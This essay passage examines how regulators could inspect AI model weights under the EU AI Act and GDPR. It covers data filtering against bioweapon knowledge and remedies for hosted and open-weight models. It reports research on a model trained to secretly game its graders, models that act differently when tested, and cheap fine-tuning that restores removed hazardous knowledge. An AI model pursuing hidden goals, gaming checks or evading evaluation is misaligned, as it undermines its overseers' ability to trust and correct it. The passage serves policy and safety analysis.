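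Regulators will have to wait to use this power, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

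The same regulation strengthened the AI Office. Under the amended *Article 75*, the office has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The new *Article 75a*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, allows the office to inspect such a company remotely or on site. Its officials can enter premises in the EU, copy data and question staff. The office can also order the company to provide access to its systems and explain them.

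In several chatbot investigations, developers retired models before the authorities finished. Article 75a also addresses this problem by letting the AI Office require a company to keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance. These could plausibly include the weights of a retired model, though the article doesn't say so.

If a national market surveillance authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. *Article 77*, also in the Future of Life Institute's edition, gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to information that market surveillance authorities hold under the Act. If the documents aren't enough, these bodies can ask for technical tests of a high-risk system.

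Data protection authorities seem to qualify as such bodies. But information that the AI Office collects under Article 75a can serve only the purposes of the AI Act. It is therefore doubtful whether an authority could use the office's inspection of ChatGPT to decide a complaint under the GDPR.

| Provision | Whether it reaches weights | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58(1) | Probably, as "information necessary" | In force since 2018, with no published use on a large language model's weights |
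| AI Act, Article 91 | Probably not, since it covers documents and information | In use |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, under the implementing rules | In force, with no evaluation publicly reported |
| AI Act, Article 74 | Not mentioned | Waiting for the high-risk rules |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Possibly, through an order for access to a system | In force, with some procedural rules still in draft |

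The draft regulation in the last row concerns enforcement proceedings over AI systems. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute supports the draft's safeguards for access to the file but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

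The Commission has started with written questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). They are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

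According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asks what access developers give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations. It also asks how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups, who want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They argue that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU should build the capacity to verify.

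The letter identifies a weakness, and the Canadian case shows how much a regulator without this capacity may have to accept without checking. But it is too early to conclude that the Commission is avoiding evaluations. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to assess compliance only after finding the developer's information insufficient, and it had been collecting that information for only three months.

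### What outside evaluators and US states can demand

Developers can show they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

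Under the code, evaluators should get access that is adequate for the evaluation, which can include internal values such as activations. After release, companies also promise some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The version with the fewest safeguards would help in tests for personal data, because refusals can hide what the weights retain. But API access can be enough, and the developer largely decides what is adequate. The code doesn't give evaluators a general right to inspect weights, and it covers systemic risks, not individual complaints.

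American state laws require less of developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law, as signed, requires a developer to let officials or auditors examine a model's internals. SB 53 mentions weights mainly to require that the framework explain how the developer secures unreleased ones. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

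### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that rigorous audits require more than the ability to query a model, since queries only show how it behaves on the inputs an auditor tries. With access to the weights, an auditor can use gradients to calculate which changes to an input would bring out a particular answer, and can fine-tune the model to check for abilities that its safety training suppressed. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built the model, including its documentation, code and training data.

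An experiment by Anthropic gives some support to this argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to score well with the automated graders used in its training by exploiting their known biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then asked four teams, who had not been told the goal, to investigate the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

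The result is striking but hard to generalise from. Four teams are a very small sample, and the fourth may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A retained phone number may also be harder to find than a hidden goal, because it may appear in only one situation, while a hidden goal affects a model's behaviour in many.

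For personal data, Zhang and Mireshghallah's Enron experiment is better evidence, because it extracted extra addresses by training the model further, which requires the weights or at least permission to fine-tune the model.

An authority investigating Anna's complaint would ideally have both the weights and the training data. It could find the exact text that came before her number on each page in the training data, then use the weights to calculate how likely the model is to continue that text with the number.

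Not every investigation needs white-box access. If a chatbot gives out Anna's number in response to an ordinary question, the authority already has good evidence it can act on. Access to the weights matters most when queries don't turn up any personal data and the developer claims the model contains none.

### Trade secrets

Developers of closed models treat their weights as trade secrets, and a competitor with a copy could run the model without paying for its training. EU trade secret law doesn't give developers a right to refuse a regulator's request for the weights, because it leaves in place rules that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. The more practical question is what happens to the information once a regulator has it.

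The GDPR binds an authority's staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave. The European Commission's more detailed rules on evaluations require it to assess outside experts' information security before appointing them, and require the experts to commit to keeping what they learn confidential.

The rules also protect secrets in the Commission's files. A developer facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, which may include another company's confidential documents. The developer gets redacted versions, and normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full documents. These outsiders must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or one of its competitors within three years after the investigation ends. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

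### Security of the weights

Confidentiality rules don't prevent theft. Sending a model's weights to a regulator creates another copy that could be stolen, and the regulator's computers may be less secure than the developer's. Casper and colleagues therefore propose technical and physical safeguards as well as legal ones. Auditors could work at the developer's premises, or remotely through an interface that lets them run white-box tests without downloading the weights.

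Limits on outgoing data could make it much safer to give auditors access to a model's weights. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while an auditor's results might take up 10 megabytes, which is 80,000 times less. A system that let out only small files would allow auditors to export their results but make stealing the weights very slow. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had started limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

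Testing on the developer's computers creates a different problem, because the developer can watch the test. If it sees in its logs that an auditor is asking about Anna Kowalska's phone number, it could block the number before the test is over or prepare a defence on that point. Under its rules, the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

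This is a sensible power, but companies also use logs to detect theft. If someone copied the weights during an unlogged evaluation, it might be impossible to find out who did it. The Commission or an independent third party could keep the logs and give them to the developer only after the evaluation, or if there was a security incident.

### Staff expertise

An authority can use access to a model's weights only if its staff can analyse them. Most data protection authorities mainly employ lawyers and general technologists, and few could run the tests described above on a very large model without help.

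The EU's main answer is to share experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who support both national authorities and the AI Office. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, a job that includes model testing. Data protection authorities have a smaller arrangement, the EDPB's Support Pool of Experts. Shared software such as PANAME could also help, since an authority would not have to write its own tests.

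Money is less of an obstacle for the AI Office than for most national authorities. Under Article 75a, it can recover the full cost of supervising a company that has not complied, including staff and technical resources. This applies to its work on AI systems, and the office must still pay for investigations that find nothing wrong.

Independent experts may be harder to secure than money. The people who know most about the internals of large models often work for the companies that build them, or did until recently. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can also object to an expert they consider unqualified or not independent enough. These rules don't automatically exclude everyone with recent industry experience. That is probably wise,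 because a strict ban could leave the Commission with very few people able to do the work.

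## What carries over to the regulation of frontier models

Rules for frontier models mainly address large-scale harm, for example from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that works against the people supervising it. No data protection authority seems to have applied its reasoning about weights to such risks, so any lesson from these rulings is an inference. Four parts of the authorities' approach could plausibly transfer:

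- The developer has to show that its model lacks a property.
- The law covers what the weights contain as well as what the model outputs.
- A filter makes up for a defect in the model only under certain conditions.
- Remedies range from filtering, through retraining, to deletion.

### Proving that a model lacks something

Under the EDPB's test, a developer that calls its model anonymous has to supply the evidence. The nearest equivalent for frontier models is a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) defines as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that its system cannot cause one, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to credible AI advisers.

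Claiming that a model is anonymous is essentially an inability argument, that the model cannot produce personal data. The CNIL's exemption for well-protected systems is closer to a control argument, because the model inside the system can still produce the data and the exemption relies on the protections around it.

Inability arguments (arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability) are becoming harder to make for frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them but later ones could not, because models would cross dangerous thresholds. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 on evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known types of biological weapon. A developer in this position can't prove that its model lacks the capability,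 because the model may well have it.

Under the GDPR, a model that fails the anonymity test isn't banned, but the law's ordinary duties apply to it. Anthropic has voluntarily followed a similar rule. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) notes that the company activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people obtain or produce weapons. A regulator could make this rule compulsory by applying the stricter duties until the developer shows they are unnecessary. This is probably the most useful part of the data protection approach, because the regulator wouldn't have to prove the danger first.

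The weaknesses of documentary evidence carry over too. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise frontier safety cases for arguing that a system is safe because its developer found no problems at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash. They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case is only a rubber stamp for a decision. The EDPB's list of evidence avoids part of this problem because it starts with the choice of training data, but paperwork alone could still amount to paper safety.

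AI-written documents may make this worse. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that they can look coherent even if nobody at the company understands the argument. It proposes that the person who approves a model should have to explain the safety case, challenge it and say what they don't understand. It also notes that developers don't currently give business customers a safety case for the model they are buying, although customers need one to assess their own products. The CNIL's advice to give customers enough documentation to verify a claim of anonymity would be a good template for providing one.

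### Dangerous knowledge in the weights

The closest parallel to personal data in weights is technical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Research on the two already overlaps. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) notes that unlearning first gained attention as a response to privacy law, and adapts it to remove whole areas of hazardous knowledge instead of individual records.

To measure whether a model has knowledge that could help an attacker, Li and colleagues wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000. (*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) gives the current number as 3,668.) Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the benchmark, WMDP, covers knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a step towards it. The researchers argue that a model with a low score probably lacks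 the knowledge needed to help an attacker. But a high-scoring model isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that a low WMDP score after unlearning doesn't show that the capability is completely or robustly gone. Similarly, a failed extraction test doesn't show that a model is anonymous. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nevertheless relies on WMDP. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), capable open-weight models score 78% to 86% on the benchmark's biology questions, where guessing would give 25%.

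O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing text about dangerous biology before training would keep a model from learning the subject. They used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological threats. Their filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strict version discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

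The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and filtering didn't noticeably reduce their performance in unrelated subjects.

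In the more important test, O'Brien and colleagues checked whether someone with the weights could restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biological text they had removed. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after up to 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can typically undo safeguards added after training within several hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on dangerous topics.

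A filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when given one, so a search tool could supply what the weights lacked. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and gave it the relevant text.

### How durable the ignorance is

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

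O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that the main obstacle for an attacker may be finding good text to train on, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Maiwald and colleagues accept that an attacker may not have a suitable dataset. Neither study measured how hard it would be to assemble one for genuinely dangerous knowledge, so the real cost of an attack remains uncertain.

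If the filter finds every copy, filtering training data should protect personal data more reliably than it protects the public from a weapon. Once a developer filters out Anna Kowalska's phone number, only someone who already has the number can put it back, and that person doesn't need the model. But an attacker who collects virology papers and trains the model on them may gain a model that explains and combines them better than the attacker could.

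Newer methods may make dangerous knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about 30. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression during training. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model on medical text as it did with filtering alone.

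These results come from small models, and filtering doesn't always work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The paper also says comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered.

Regulators therefore could not currently verify compliance with a legal duty to keep all dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights. They could more realistically ask the developer to document its filter and show how much text, money and skill it takes to restore the knowledge. The GDPR's test of "means reasonably likely to be used" already takes into account the effort needed to identify a person.

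Regulating the knowledge in models also has a political risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same filtering methods can remove unwelcome opinions or knowledge of historical events. Data protection law limits this risk somewhat, because it ties the content it regulates to a person's rights and makes exceptions for freedom of expression. A rule about dangerous knowledge would need limits of its own, such as a short, public list of subjects. Even a narrow rule could do some harm, since, as Li and colleagues point out, removing knowledge of cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

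### Filters around hosted and open models

The CNIL lets safeguards compensate for a model's lack of anonymity only if users can't access the model itself. This condition carries over well to frontier models because it distinguishes hosted models from open ones.

A developer that hosts its model can add a filter for every user at once, or withdraw a bad version. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company reversed after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

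Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* without relying on privacy law. They would assess a hosted model with its safeguards in place, but an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning, so an open-weight model would count as dangerous at a lower level of capability. One skilled team can also strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The EDPB's test for anonymity rests on similar worst-case reasoning.

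The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, so its support for stricter thresholds does not obviously serve Z.AI's commercial interests. It describes how vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 before Z.AI gave wider access through an API and finally published the weights. A staged release gives a regulator time to object while the developer can still withdraw the model.

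Hosting a model doesn't settle the matter, though, because attacks that need few resources can get past even the classifiers that developers run around hosted models, as Rathi and Radford note. One filter failure may reveal a person's phone number, but one failure on a weapon question could contribute to many deaths, so an "insignificant" likelihood would have to be much lower for weapon questions than for personal data. A filter also gives no protection if someone steals the weights, so a regulator that accepts filtering should also check the developer's security.

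European lawmakers are considering a rule that relies more heavily on filters. Under Recital 33 of the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, a developer could leave sensitive data in a model if removing it meant rebuilding the model, but would have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. Hacker objects that the recital seems to displace the rights to erasure and correction, and that such a change belongs in an article. The rule would be a poor precedent for open-weight frontier models, because publishing the weights makes their contents available to third parties.

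### Which remedy should come first

The EDPB expects authorities to consider milder measures before ordering a developer to delete a model. A frontier regulator could use the same range of remedies, but they would work very differently for hosted and open models.

| Remedy | Hosted frontier model | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Covers every user at once, but attackers may get around it | Users can leave it out |
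| Refusal training or unlearning | Adds protection, but the knowledge may remain | Fine-tuning can reverse it |
| Retraining on filtered data | Expensive, but probably the most durable correction | Improves the next release, while old copies stay in use |
| Withdrawal | Stops outside use, but the developer can still run the model | Stops downloads from the developer only |
| Deletion | Also prevents internal use and later theft | Doesn't reach other people's copies |

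Starting with the mildest remedy makes sense when the harm is limited and the authority can correct a mistake later, but less so when the first serious misuse could be a catastrophe. A regulator of frontier models should probably be able to suspend a model before investigating and choosing a lasting remedy. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers suspend a release when a model crosses a red line. If developers discover the problem only after publishing the weights, other companies and public bodies have to try to limit the damage.

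Deletion also achieves less against dangerous capabilities than against personal data. If weights unlawfully hold Anna's number, storing them is a violation, and only removing the number or deleting the weights ends it. A dangerous model on a secure, disconnected server harms nobody. Withdrawing the model and storing it securely may therefore be nearly as safe as deleting it, and investigators can still examine it. Hacker considers deletion of large models a last resort because it wastes the investment and energy that went into training. Deleting a frontier model is just as wasteful, but the waste should count for less if the alternative is a serious risk of mass deaths.

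A developer could also prepare for partial removal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that concentrates knowledge of a chosen subject in a dedicated set of parameters. The developer can then remove those parameters or, as Maiwald and colleagues note, keep a complete version for trusted users. This would give regulators an option besides retraining or deleting the whole model. Like sharded training, the method works only if the developer chooses it before training starts.

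### Where the comparison breaks down

Anna's phone number is personal data even in a very weak model, because the legal definition depends only on the number's relation to her. Frontier risk, by contrast, depends on capability (what a model can do) and disposition (what it tends to do). The same fact about viruses may be harmless in one model but dangerous in another that can plan experiments. Frontier risk also depends on what other models offer, whereas under the GDPR a developer can't defend storing Anna's number by pointing out that competitors store it too. Tse and colleagues argue that releasing a model adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

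The best reply is that removing specific knowledge can still reduce the risk from capabilities that need it, but this doesn't work for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which filtering toxic text out of the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up without any particular fact. If they are right, rules about the contents of weights will do little to stop a model from deceiving its users.

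A goal is also much harder to test for than a fact. A tester who asks for Anna's number can compare the answer with the real one, but has no known correct answer to compare with when testing for a model's goals. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards. Three teams in Anthropic's auditing experiment did find a hidden goal in a model, which partly answers these concerns. But the researchers had put the goal there and could confirm the answer, whereas an auditor of a real model wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

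Data protection cases also often start with someone who has been wronged. Anna can complain, supply the prompt that produced her number, and confirm that the number is hers. Nobody has a comparable personal claim when a model has learned too much virology. Privacy authorities also open cases on their own initiative, and a frontier regulator can partly replace complainants with incident reports, whistleblowers and expert tests. The pressure a complainant puts on the regulator is harder to replace. Under Article 78 of the GDPR, Anna can go to court if the authority doesn't handle her complaint. Unless lawmakers give somebody a similar right, a frontier regulator that does nothing may face no legal challenge.

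Data protection authorities have no mandate over catastrophic risk. A model could contain no personal data, comply fully with the GDPR and still help someone make a weapon. Stretching privacy law to cover this would be a mistake, because courts could reasonably object that the authority was using its powers for another purpose. Lawmakers can instead give the task to another body, as the EU did with the AI Office. That body can use the data protection authorities' methods without relying on their legal powers.

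### When privacy and auditing conflict

Deleting training data can destroy evidence that a safety auditor needs. Suppose a developer deletes its training data promptly, as privacy regulators generally prefer, and a year later its model gives someone instructions for making a toxin. The instructions may have come from a page that the training data filter missed, or the model may have derived them from harmless chemistry. A better filter would help only in the first case, and investigators may be unable to tell which case it was without the training data.

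Deleting the weights would be worse, because nobody could then repeat the test or examine the model's internals. A developer under investigation for a safety failure might welcome a privacy order to delete its model. A problematic model can also be useful for comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues could attribute the gaps in their filtered models' knowledge to the filter only because they also had an unfiltered model.

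The GDPR leaves some room for a compromise. Its right to erasure has exceptions for legal claims and for data that the law requires the controller to keep, and restriction of processing allows the controller to keep storing the data. A frontier law could build on this by requiring developers to keep sealed copies of the weights and training records for a fixed period, with access only for investigators. Without the time limit, developers could use "safety" as an excuse to keep everything. Quebec's privacy commission has already objected to the way OpenAI keeps old training data in a restricted archive.

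An auditor that searches training data containing personal data needs a lawful basis too, because the GDPR counts consulting personal data as processing. A public authority can normally rely on its legal duties. A private auditor could act on the developer's instructions, as its processor, but this would weaken the auditor's independence. If it acts independently, it needs its own basis, and a legitimate interest isn't enough for sensitive data. Lawmakers who want independent audits of training data should therefore authorise them explicitly.

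Auditors can often avoid reading personal data. To check a filter for dangerous biology, they could run searches on the developer's computers and take away only counts and error rates. King and Saade recommend both removing personal data from training data and making training data more transparent. These aims conflict less if the personal data is removed first, because masked files are safer to show to outsiders. Safety audits have a similar problem with dangerous text. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues didn't publish the documents they had filtered out, but an auditor would need to see at least a sample of such documents to check a developer's filter.

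### What slow enforcement suggests

Courts annulled two prominent GDPR fines within days of each other in March 2026. The Court of Rome annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI because the data protection authority no longer had jurisdiction. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, a Luxembourg court had just annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality before fining it.

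Both cases failed on matters that a regulator can prepare for, not because the court found that the company had obeyed the law. The AI Act avoids the problem in the Italian case by making the Commission responsible for general-purpose models throughout the EU, so a developer can't change regulators by opening an office elsewhere. Proportionality will still be an issue. If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a frontier model, it should expect to explain in court why a filter or a staged release wouldn't have been enough.

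Enforcement was also slow. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany began looking into ChatGPT in spring 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force that April. Three years later, Cross-Border Data Forum found that the annulled Italian decision was still the only final one in Europe about the chatbot's launch. It still credits regulators with real changes, mostly through temporary measures or negotiation, but notes that informal agreements don't establish what the law requires of other companies.

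For frontier models, this suggests that a regulator's most valuable power is to delay a release. Before a launch, developers have a strong reason to cooperate, and the regulator can still prevent copies of open weights from spreading. This power would sometimes hold up a useful model on weak evidence. Lawmakers could limit such delays by letting a suspension expire after a few weeks unless the regulator has tested the model and given reasons that a court can review quickly.
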